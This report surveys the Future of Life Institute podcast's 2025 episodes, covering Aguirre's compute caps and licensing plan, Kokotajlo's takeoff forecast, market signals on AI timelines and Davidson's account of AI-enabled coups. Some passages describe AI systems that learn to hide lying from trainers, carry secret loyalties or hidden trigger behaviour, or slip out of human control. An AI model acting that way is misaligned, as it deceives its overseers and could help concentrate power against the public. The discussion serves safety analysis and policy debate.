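# The Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2025: AI agents, AGI timelines and superintelligence

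## The institute, its podcast and the 2025 episodes in outline

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce the risk of global catastrophe from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and others founded it in 2014. The podcast's *About* page lists grantmaking, education and policy advocacy as the institute's work, and the United Nations, the US government and the European Union as the bodies it tries to influence. In October 2021 FLI announced a multi-year, $25 million grants programme for research on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

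FLI became known for its open letters and declarations. A 2015 letter from AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for AI research and policy, came out of a 2017 FLI conference in California. The last principle allowed for the development of superintelligence, provided that it served widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity. In March 2023, the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major laboratory announced a pause. FLI's position had hardened by 2025. In March, Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* argued for controllable tools in place of autonomous AGI, and in October the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on its development.

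### Terms the guests use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. Much of the year's argument was about whether AGI would lead to superintelligence, and how quickly.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, so a guest with "short timelines" expects AGI within a few years. Timelines often can't be compared because the forecasters have different levels in mind. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes three tiers of capability, while other guests use the single term AGI.

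An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Suppose some customers of an online shop cannot pay. A chatbot can suggest likely causes to the shop's engineer. An agent with access to the shop's systems can read the error logs, find and change the faulty code, run the tests, try another fix if they fail, and report back once payments go through.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what its developers or humanity intend, and those intentions can differ. A system secretly loyal to one chief executive would do what that executive intended but might be a disaster for everyone else. This case came up in Tom Davidson's summer interview about coups.

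### The podcast and its host

The podcast has run since 2015. Play Podcasts, a directory that tracks the Future of Life Institute feed, listed 269 episodes by June 2026, including 55 from 2019, the busiest year. About half of those 55 were probably from *Not Cool*, a series of climate interviews; the institute's archive lists 27 episodes of it between September and November 2019. The *AI Alignment Podcast* ran for 29 episodes from 2018 to 2020, and the eight episodes of *Imagine A World*, released in autumn 2023, pictured a 2045 in which things had gone well.

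Lucas Perry hosted the show in the early 2020s, when it covered a wide range of subjects. Guests in 2021 discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, the repair of the ozone layer, the Pentagon's view of climate change, and whether an object from outside the solar system might be an alien artefact. My Podcast Data, which catalogues Future of Life Institute episodes with their notes, lists Perry's name as late as 4 March 2022, under an interview with Daniela and Dario Amodei about their young company Anthropic. No episodes appeared for the next seven months. The podcast resumed on 6 October 2022 with shorter interviews, several of them split into two or three weekly parts. The notes from that autumn don't name a host, but Gus Docker most likely took over then. In December 2025, the archive page on FLI's website still displayed listeners' praise for "Lucas".

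Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker* page, he is also active in Effective Altruism Denmark, part of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and that has long treated AI risk as a priority. He hosts and directs the podcast, so he presumably has a large say in who is invited and what they are asked. FLI is open about all this, but the staff of a campaigning organisation choose the guests, who are therefore not a fair sample of expert opinion. In March 2025, for example, Docker interviewed Aguirre, FLI's executive director, about Aguirre's own essay.

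Nearly every episode is a long conversation between Docker and one guest. The nine 2025 episodes with running times listed in the directories last from 61 minutes to just over two hours. Their median is 79 minutes, compared with 65 for the whole catalogue. The podcast is described as weekly on the Future of Life Institute site, but in 2025 episodes came out closer to every ten days. Two of that year's episodes were reruns of interviews from *The Cognitive Revolution*, hosted by Nathan Labenz. One was with Gleave and the other with Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind.

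Only partial audience figures are public. On the app Castbox, the Future of Life Institute show had 1,002 subscribers and 40,692 plays in late 2025, an average of about 160 plays for each of the 253 episodes then listed. On Zencastr, a podcast hosting service, the episode *Michael Baggot on Superintelligence and Transhumanism from a Catholic Perspective* had 3,700 plays about a month after its release. Neither figure covers YouTube, Apple or Spotify, where the show also appears. The institute's newsletter, which has a different audience, has more than 70,000 subscribers.

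### The episodes of 2025

FLI's archive omits many of the year's episodes. In December it listed eight episodes from 23 May to 12 December, while the feed carried at least 22 from the same period. Together, the archive, the official episode pages, the feed and the app listings name 31 episodes from 2025 and give exact dates for 16 of them.

The true total for 2025 is probably about 36 episodes. One listing of Future of Life Institute episodes showed 228 when the interview with Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, was the newest, and Castbox showed 253 when the philosopher William MacAskill's was the newest. Of the 25 episodes added between those counts, 20 have known guests. The other five or so date from the spring, between Erdil's interview and Ben Goertzel's on 23 May, and the count below leaves them out.

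Each episode is counted once, under the subject that comes first in its title and the opening of its show notes. The chapter list breaks ties. "Timelines" covers how fast and how far AI might advance. "Alignment" includes security and the control of AI systems. "Power" covers both seizures of power by a small group and the gradual loss of power by most people. "Policy" covers rules, institutions and outside scrutiny of AI developers. A range in the date column means that the episode could be dated only by its position in the feed, between two episodes with known dates.

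| Date in 2025 | Guest | Subject | Counted under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | David Dalrymple | Safeguarded AI, an attempt at AI with verified safety | Alignment |
| 24 January | Michael Baggot | A Catholic view of superintelligence and transhumanism | Other |
| 14 February | Ann Pace | Biobanking and conservation | Other |
| 14 February–13 March | Jeffrey Ladish | How people could lose control of AI | Alignment |
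| 14 February–13 March | Samir Varma | Whether AIs could have free will | Other |
| 13 March | Anthony Aguirre | *Keep the Future Human* | Policy |
| 13 March–23 May | Nicholas Carlini (cross-post) | Attacks on neural networks and the difficulty of defence | Alignment |
| 13 March–23 May | Ege Erdil | A model of computing power and automation | Timelines |
| 23 May | Ben Goertzel | The first AGI and the bottlenecks after it | Timelines |
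| 23 May–15 August | Michael Nielsen | Whether institutions can handle dual-use knowledge | Policy |
| 23 May–15 August | Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse | What benchmarks measure and where AI is heading | Timelines |
| 23 May–15 August | Ed Newton-Rex | AI training on copyrighted work | Other |
| 23 May–15 August | Daniel Susskind | AI's economic effects and the future of work | Economy |
| 23 May–15 August | Daniel Kokotajlo | How much AI could speed up AI research | Timelines |
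| 23 May–15 August | Anders Sandberg | Society after superintelligence | Other |
| 23 May–15 August | Tom Davidson | Coups carried out with AI | Power |
| 23 May–15 August | Calum Chace | Unemployment from automated thinking | Economy |
| 15 August | Benjamin Todd | Reasoning models, agents and the limits of growth by 2030 | Timelines |
| 22 August | Esben Kran | Security in a world with AGI | Alignment |
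| 1 September | Basil Halperin | What interest rates imply about AI | Timelines |
| 10 September | Luke Drago | Why AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people | Economy |
| 10–26 September | Nate Soares | The case that superintelligence means extinction | Alignment |
| 26 September | Beatrice Erkers | Two alternatives to the race for AGI | Policy |
| 3 October | Adam Gleave (cross-post) | Whether layers of imperfect safeguards can work | Alignment |
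| 3 October–7 November | Parmy Olson | How AI laboratories became product companies | Other |
| 3 October–7 November | Maya Ackerman | Machine creativity | Other |
| 7 November | Karl Koch | Whistleblowers at AI companies | Policy |
| 14 November | William MacAskill | Making the future good as well as safe | Other |
| 27 November | Tyler Johnston | Transparency, and OpenAI's subpoenas against critics | Policy |
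| 12 December | Steven Adler | Company races and the limits of safety tests | Policy |
| 23 December | David Duvenaud | How people could lose power without a takeover | Power |

Thirty of the 31 episodes from 2025 are mainly about AI. The exception is Future of Life Institute's *Ann Pace on using Biobanking and Genomic Sequencing to Conserve Biodiversity* (2025), which includes a chapter on recovery after a global catastrophe. The podcast's focus has narrowed since it devoted a whole autumn to the climate.

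By main subject, six episodes are about timelines, six about alignment, six about policy, three about the economy, two about power and eight about other matters. Several could be classified differently. Soares ends with a plea for an international ban, Drago worries about who keeps political influence once labour loses its value, and Newton-Rex wants fairer treatment for the people whose work trains the models. Moving Soares and Newton-Rex to policy and Drago to power would make policy the largest named subject, with eight episodes. FLI also leans towards policy in its official feed, where it lists Duvenaud, Johnston and Adler under "Governance & Policy".

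The order of the subjects depends less on such choices. Five of the six episodes on timelines came out between 23 May and 1 September, and four of the six on policy came out after mid-September. The missing spring episodes could raise either total, but the podcast would still have turned towards policy in the autumn.

Show notes are enough for a count of this kind, but not much more. Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025), the official page for the year's first episode, has a short summary, a link and a list of chapter times, but no transcript. The notes to Davidson's interview list his estimates of the risk of a coup over the next five and thirty years as a topic at one hour and 33 minutes, but don't include the numbers. Even the spelling of names can vary, as with Adler, who is Steven in the title of his episode and Stephen in the notes below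 it. Zencastr has machine transcripts of the show, but they garble names and do not mark who is speaking, so a reader can mistake a question from Docker for a guest's opinion. Many of the guests came on to discuss something they had written, and where an essay, paper or book exists, it is a safer guide to what they think.

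## January to June 2025: the case for tools instead of autonomous AGI

The main policy argument on the podcast in the first half of 2025 was Aguirre's view that governments should keep companies from building AGI and turn the industry towards tools. Docker interviewed him on 13 March for Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), eight days after the essay of that name came out.

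In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) uses AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence". Such a system acts with little supervision, handles many kinds of task, including new ones, and does them at expert level. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4 was general but needed a person to direct it. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, works at expert level but only on one problem. Aguirre defines "full" AGI as able to do roughly all human intellectual work as well as the best experts. This is well above the usual definition, which requires AGI to perform about as well as people, because no single person could do all that work at that level.

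### Why Aguirre expects AGI to replace people

Labour costs make up a large share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Aguirre thinks companies will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace an employee, but much less for a tool that makes the employee faster. He argues that only AGI can take over whole jobs. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise while machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once too much of the work is automated. If so, stopping short of AGI would keep the productivity gains without the fall in wages.

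People would lose control in much the same way. A chief executive whose competitors take advice from AGI has to take it too, and after enough good advice ends up approving decisions that nobody in the company can understand. AGI would also be better than people at designing AI, so it would lead to superintelligence, a step whose timing Daniel Kokotajlo tried to predict in a summer episode. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws ordered everyone to do what the fern wants, the fern wouldn't be in control. He says this "approaches a mathematical fact", which is too strong. In a footnote he concedes that the formal results behind it have had less scrutiny than ordinary mathematics, and he hopes some very carefully built system might be provably safe.

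### Tool AI and the four policies

Aguirre defines tool AI as AI that never has high autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. It could be a narrow system like AlphaFold, or a general one that answers questions without acting on the answers. Engineers could also build a larger system out of limited parts that people can inspect. If a tool does act by itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The best reason would be a formal proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. He cites David Dalrymple, the podcast's first guest of 2025, who works on AI with such guarantees. So far such proofs cover only short programs and simple properties.

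Aguirre thinks people would give up little by building tools instead of autonomous AGI. They would wait longer for some cures, but they could still build AGI later if it became safe, whereas a disaster could not be undone. He admits that keeping such tools from becoming autonomous is hard, since a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent.

His first two policies deal with computing power, which he counts in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Developers would have to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Governments would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The training total would include the computation used to generate any AI-made training data. If a small model was trained on a larger one's outputs, the total would also include the larger model's training. Without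 these rules, a company could split the work between models and stay under the cap.

The third policy would make anyone who builds or runs a system strong in all three properties liable for the harm it does, even without proof that they were at fault. Aguirre would also make executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used at most a tenth of the capped computing power.

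The last policy is a system of licences, with requirements that grow with the risk:

| Tier | Kind of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
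| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is 50 times Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cap is less generous than that multiple suggests, because GPT-4 was already two years old when he wrote. He estimates that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, 100,000 of them running at full capacity would reach the cap in just under four months. No system had passed the cap by then, but it would probably have started to limit the largest developers within a few years.

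### Docker's objections

Docker discussed whether reasoning models undermine compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing power it needs. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before they answer. Part of their ability therefore comes from computing done after training, which a cap on training compute would not limit.

Aguirre's answer in the essay is a cap on running speed. He estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does. For o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, his estimate rises to about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, because the model probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle and people take 10 to 100 seconds. The proposed limit is also 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so a model as inefficient as o3 could roughly match human speed on such puzzles, while a more efficient one could legally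 solve them much faster.

Efficiency gains are a problem for the training cap too. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the same performance took 2.5 times less computing each year. At that rate, a system that needed the full 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 could be trained with the computing used for GPT-4 a little over four years later. He accepts that a cap wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable models became more efficient at this rate, and he would let an international agency lower it.

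Docker returned to the subject in the June episode, *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?*, predicting that very advanced models would run on smartphones. His guest Michael Nielsen, a physicist who spent years on quantum computing, replied that a $30,000 chip should keep its advantage over a phone as long as larger models work better. But Nielsen also expects computing to keep getting cheaper, which would make small clusters harder to police.

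In the March interview, Aguirre also argues that alignment isn't enough. He says nobody knows how to make a system care about what people want rather than act as if it does. Even a perfectly obedient AGI would let companies replace their staff and governments watch everyone. A state that believes its rival is about to control AGI would also have a reason to sabotage the rival's training runs or attack its chip factories, and Aguirre thinks this could end in a major war.

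Nielsen is more critical of alignment research than Aguirre is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots friendly enough to sell, he says, and so helped bring in the billions of dollars that sped up the race. He would rather see people work on the world around the models, such as on computer security and monitoring for biological threats.

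More of the March interview was about how to coordinate a slowdown than about either of these questions. Under Aguirre's plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap, and would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Within about a year it would require registration of large training runs and put controls on the chips. China, the United States and other countries able to make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

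The chips make this more plausible than it sounds. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch them, and TSMC makes the vast majority of the chips. A chip can show roughly where it is by quickly returning a signed message, since no signal travels faster than light. It can also be designed to stop working unless a regulator renews its permission. None of this would make a government want a treaty, though. Aguirre's plan requires both China and the United States to decide for themselves that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and he admits that major powers have rarely let others stop them from developing a technology they badly wanted.

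Every state signed the treaties that phased out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and Nielsen offers this as a hopeful precedent. But industry had substitutes for CFCs that did much the same job. Aguirre and several other guests disagree about whether tool AI could be a substitute for AGI.

### Whether tools would stay tools

Nielsen doubts it, and says in the Future of Life Institute interview that companies have a strong interest in making AI more agentic, even for trivial reasons. For example, a romantic chatbot is more appealing if it can buy its user flowers. He also mentions the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated trading programs weren't agents in a full human sense, but they had goals of a kind and could move enormous sums. He can't see a clear test for when a system stops being a tool. Aguirre's licences would need such a test, because a system's tier and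 its developer's liability can depend on whether a regulator counts the system as autonomous.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, discussed agents at length with Docker in a Future of Life Institute episode, probably one of the spring episodes missing from the count above. They talked about what holds agents back, how long a task they can complete, and sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Mowshowitz says he would love to join AI enthusiasts in fighting for nuclear power and new housing, but he calls it absurd to assume that systems more capable than people, which can be copied and run in parallel, are safe by default. A calculation in Aguirre's essay helps explain why agents lagged behind chatbots and why they could catch up quickly. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about half the time. At 99%,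 it has about even odds of finishing a 69-step task, and at 99.9%, a task of nearly 700 steps. These figures are for an agent that never notices its own mistakes; one that can correct them would do better.

A tool can be dangerous even if it never acts alone. Nielsen's main argument is that any deep understanding of nature can be used to build and to destroy. Physicists discovered the neutron 13 years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and he doubts that they were thinking about weapons. His modern example is AlphaFold, which drug designers are enthusiastic about, but similar methods might one day help someone design a virus. AlphaFold is also one of Aguirre's models of safe, narrow AI. Aguirre partly accepts the point in a footnote, saying that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. The same reasoning could apply to much of chemistry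 and computer security, in which case much of the tool AI he wants would also need strict rules.

Nielsen also finds it hard to argue about such dangers, because sceptics want a detailed account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and a sufficiently detailed account would be a recipe for one. He has come to support open models, which anyone can download, as long as private companies are building comparable systems. Outside researchers can attack an open model as hard as they like without its developer's permission. Aguirre would restrict the release of powerful open models because users can remove the safeguards, and Docker raised a similar objection with Nielsen, that nobody can recall a model once it has been released.

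### Guarantees before AGI, or after it

Ben Goertzel, who helped to introduce the term AGI in the 2000s and now runs the AI company SingularityNET, disagrees with Aguirre more deeply. In *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, released on 23 May, he says that language models with minor additions could do something like 95% of human jobs, because most jobs need no fundamental creativity. He calls the figure hand-wavy, but if it is even roughly right, stopping short of AGI would not protect most workers. He thinks the slowness of institutions does protect them. Friends of his automated the McDonald's drive-through, and it worked, but the company withdrew the system for organisational reasons. In another spring episode, *How Close Are We to AGI?*, the economist Ege Erdil discusses a model of how growing computing power leads to automation and how that might affect wages.

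Goertzel doesn't expect anyone to align AGI in the sense of fixing its values in advance, because people's values conflict with one another and keep changing. For example, he gives money to poor people he meets in Africa, then goes home to Seattle and buys a keyboard. Written rules don't help much, since any rule leaves room for interpretation. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, robots with orders to guard people from harm take away their power tools and drug them when they are sad. Goertzel would raise an AGI more as parents raise a child, through shared activity, along with a few principles. He would also give it the goal of changing its own goals slowly and in contact with people. He says its values would then be approximately right, with no guarantee.

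Aguirre sees the lack of a guarantee as a reason not to build AGI. Goertzel replies that guarantees are impractical for now because they slow systems down too much. A defence he designed against one kind of attack on language models makes them about half as fast and does not guarantee protection against other attacks. Encrypting a program's calculations while it runs slows it down several hundred times. He hopes that the first AGI will work out how to make systems secure without slowing them down so much. That puts a great deal of trust in a system whose values he says nobody can guarantee, and he has a stake in the outcome because he is building a candidate for the first AGI. Aguirre's plan to get guarantees before building AGI is safer, but only if every leading developer agrees to it.

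Goertzel expects AGI around 2029 and superintelligence one to three years later. He doesn't think a shortage of chips or data would delay superintelligence much, because an AGI could rewrite the inefficient software it runs on. The most likely cause of delay is the AGI's caution about changing itself, and competition between countries could override that caution. If he is right, caps on computing power would do little once AGI existed, so they would have to prevent it from being built.

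Docker's interview with the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, Future of Life Institute's *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)* (2025), covered what benchmarks measure and which tasks AI could and couldn't handle. Aguirre's evidence shows why these questions mattered. He gives o3 a score of 88% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, against an average of 70% for human experts, but says most AI systems still couldn't carry out complex plans that need high accuracy. He expected developers to fix this mainly with known techniques, and gave only a 5% chance that human-level planning would need a new one.

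Hastings-Woodhouse and Docker also discussed the leading companies' plans for AGI, which Docker's summary describes as vague. Aguirre has the same complaint. The companies plan to use each generation of AI to align the next, and he thinks this assumes what they need to show. This is a fair criticism of a plan for systems nobody has built, but the guarantees he proposes are also still mostly a research programme.

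### The campaign around the essay

FLI also promoted the essay beyond the podcast. It released a video, *We Can't Stop AI* (2025), the day after publication, and ran a creative contest with more than $100,000 in prizes. Aguirre also made the argument on other shows, including *Intelligent Machines*, as TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* recounts. The video's title refers to AI in general. According to the campaign's website, people can't and shouldn't prevent that, but they should prevent systems that combine the three properties until someone can guarantee that they are secure.

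In the essay, Aguirre asked the US government for funding as well as restrictions. A congressional advisory commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Aguirre thought this would mostly provoke China into starting its own, and proposed an "Apollo project" for controllable AI instead. It would fund security features on chips, formal proofs about AI systems, more secure software and scientific research with AI. He also wanted a stronger version of the reporting rule that had lapsed when the government rescinded its 2023 executive order on AI. The essay gives his personal opinions, but he describes them as compatible with FLI's official position and thanks several FLI staff for comments.

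On 11 May 2026, Aguirre, by then FLI's chief executive, returned to the podcast with a series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he describes four races to replace people: for their attention, their emotional attachment, their work, and finally for superintelligence. The 2025 essay had discussed attention late and fairly briefly, among the risks of tools that Aguirre thought manageable. He now put it first, so his case began with products people already used. He still argued for purpose-built tools under human control, with legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

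## July to 1 September 2025: how fast AI might advance and who would control it

Aguirre's plan depends on governments having a year or more to negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks they might not have that long. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one in which companies keep racing and lose control of their AI, and another in which they slow down enough to align it. Kokotajlo explained the reasoning to Docker on 3 July, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)*.

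### Kokotajlo's model of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. Kokotajlo divides it into steps and asks how long human researchers would need for each one if they had no help from AI and no new chips. He then shortens that time by a research multiplier, the number of times faster the work goes with AI. The numbers come from a supplement to the scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*:

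| Level of AI | Date in the scenario | Research multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next level (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: as good as the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaper | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher: as good as the best human at the whole job, but faster and cheaper | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
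| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Superintelligence: far better than the best human at every intellectual task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

To meet the "faster and cheaper" standard, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI coders for each of its human researchers, with each AI finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would then go about 100 times faster, but the first multiplier is only 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

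A multiplier of 2,000 doesn't mean that every measure of AI improves 2,000 times as fast. For example, the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling, but it can't fall forever. Kokotajlo claims that AI would reach that limit in a few weeks, while people would take decades.

The last step would take people 95 years, or 1,140 months. To finish it in six weeks, or 1.5 months, AI would have to speed up research 760 times on average. The multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000 during this step, so an average of 760 is reasonable if the other numbers are right. But the result depends heavily on the 95-year estimate. If people would need a million years, the top of the range, AI would take 500 years even at a multiplier of 2,000. If they would need only 2.4 years, AI could finish in about a day.

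Kokotajlo's best guess is that the whole takeoff will last about a year, though he says it could go five times faster or several times slower. In the scenario, it lasts nine months. The supplement's median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100.

Docker objected that computing power would be a bottleneck, since companies have to buy chips and build data centres before they can train better models. Kokotajlo replied that his estimates already assume a fixed supply of chips, with AI speeding up only the improvement of algorithms. He thinks algorithms can still improve a great deal. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of ordinary size and learned from much less data than a language model does, so in principle a fairly small rack of chips could run a system as clever as von Neumann. Engineers could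 also make it much larger than a brain, and its copies could learn from one another.

This is a good argument that existing chips could run a superhuman researcher, but a weaker one that anyone could find the right algorithm within months, because finding it takes experiments, which also need chips. The philosopher Toby Ord says in an interview with Wiblin that AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion in capability, but that the possibility is credible enough to prepare for.

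Kokotajlo says his guesses about human research draw on decades of experience with ordinary science, but he wouldn't put too much weight on them. Each event he adds to a scenario also makes the whole scenario less likely. By July he thought 2028 or even 2029 was a better guess than 2027 for the start of takeoff. In November 2025, he and his colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and their median forecasts had been somewhat later.

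The length of takeoff determines who finds out in time to act. If it took two months, Kokotajlo says, superintelligence might exist before the president knew that AI had automated the research. The company building it would also have little reason to sell its best models, since it could use the same chips to improve them. If takeoff lasted several years, competitors, officials and the public could watch it happen, and companies would still need customers and investors.

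A fast takeoff would also leave less time for alignment. Developers can train a system on its behaviour but can't directly read its goals, so if they punish it whenever they catch it lying, it may just learn to avoid getting caught. Kokotajlo thinks people could solve this problem, but he expects company leaders to keep choosing speed over safer designs. He therefore wants companies to publish their test results, the goals they try to give their models, and their reasons for thinking the training works, so that outside experts can check them. He roughly estimates that 700 people have spent at least a year on how to control systems at the level of AGI or above, and that only about ten might be working on it at the company that reaches that level first.

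### Limits to growth, and what investors expect

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave Docker a broader account of growth on 15 August. The episode, *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, begins with reasoning models. Developers improve these with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, for example to maths problems. Todd expected agents to be the next stage.

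He and Docker discussed three feedback loops. AI could improve the algorithms used to build AI, which is the loop in Kokotajlo's model. It could also design better chips and help factories produce them faster. In the third loop, robots could build more robots and the factories that make them. Better algorithms can be used almost at once, but chips and robots need materials, machines and buildings, so those loops would probably be slower. If they started, the economic effects could be enormous. One chapter of the episode is about robots that work for about 20 cents an hour.

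Todd also discussed limits to scaling that could arrive by around 2030, including shortages of chips and electric power. These limits matter for Kokotajlo's forecast too, because although his takeoff needs no new chips, companies must first reach the superhuman coder, and so far their progress has relied on ever more computing power. If they ran into the limits before AI could do much of the research, progress would probably slow. Todd thought people should start preparing before they know how fast AI will advance. More than a third of the interview was about how to do this, for example by saving more money and learning skills that are either close to AI or far from it.

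On 1 September, in Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, the University of Virginia economist Basil Halperin asked whether investors believed such forecasts. His argument comes from an essay he published in January 2023 with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish. If investors expected AI to cause either very fast growth or extinction within about 30 years, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be high. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer soon, or to die, so lenders have less money to offer and borrowers must pay higher rates.

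Economists usually express this with a version of the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having things now to having them later, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The last term is g, the expected yearly growth in consumption, multiplied by θ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1, expected growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction. The real interest rate is then 3%. If everyone comes to expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. It also rises to 11% if expected growth stays at 2% but everyone expects an 8% risk of extinction each year. Halperin prefers interest rates to share prices because interest rates rise in both cases, while share prices might rise in one and fall in the other.

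Real rates were below zero in 2020 and 2021. They rose by two to three percentage points over the next four years, but Halperin thought this was probably because central banks were fighting inflation. He didn't consider 2025 rates particularly high, and took this as a sign that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon.

There are several reasons why markets might be wrong or hard to read:

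- **Long bets are expensive.** An investor who disagrees with the market about the 2030s may have to tie up money for years. Halperin compares this to betting on elections, where hopeless candidates can have surprisingly good odds four years before the vote.
- **Companies keep secrets.** Their staff may know about progress that investors haven't heard of.
- **AI could create new goods.** If money could buy a much longer life in 2040, people might save more for it even if they expected to be rich. In the formula, this would make θ smaller.
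- **A few people could get most of the gains.** Average growth would then be a poor guide to what most savers expect for themselves.

Some investors had already bet on rapid progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose debate with Halperin inspired the essay, had started a hedge fund that reportedly managed $1.5 billion and had returned 47%. He expects interest rates to rise once bond traders take AI seriously. But Halperin said banks and consultancies had, on average, hardly changed their ten-year growth forecasts. Low rates are therefore good evidence of what most investors believed in 2025, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

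### Who would control advanced AI

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, worries that people could use AI to seize power. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, released on 17 July, he points out that coups have always needed helpers. Some soldiers have to take part, senior officers have to stand aside, and the public can go on strike. Leaders who could replace all these people with AI and robots would no longer need their consent. Davidson thinks the danger increases sharply at that point, because people can still refuse as long as AI only helps them do their jobs.

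He describes three routes to a coup:

- **Singular loyalty.** AI systems openly obey one person, most likely a head of state. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, or replace civil servants with AI that never objects. Davidson compares this to Venezuela and Hungary, where elected leaders removed checks on their power little by little.
- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems seem to follow the law but really serve someone else, such as the head of the company that built them. Researchers have already trained simple models that behave normally until they meet a particular cue. Davidson says these are far too crude to be dangerous, but they show that hidden behaviour is possible.
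- **Exclusive access.** A small group has much more capable AI than anyone else and uses it to outdo its opponents in political strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks. This is most likely if takeoff is fast and one company gets far ahead.

Davidson guesses that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is about 10% over the next 30 years, and that the risk of a coup without AI would be about 2%. He gives no number for the next five years. He says he wouldn't see any risk in the next five years if AI couldn't speed up AI research, so his short-term worry depends on a takeoff like the one Kokotajlo describes.

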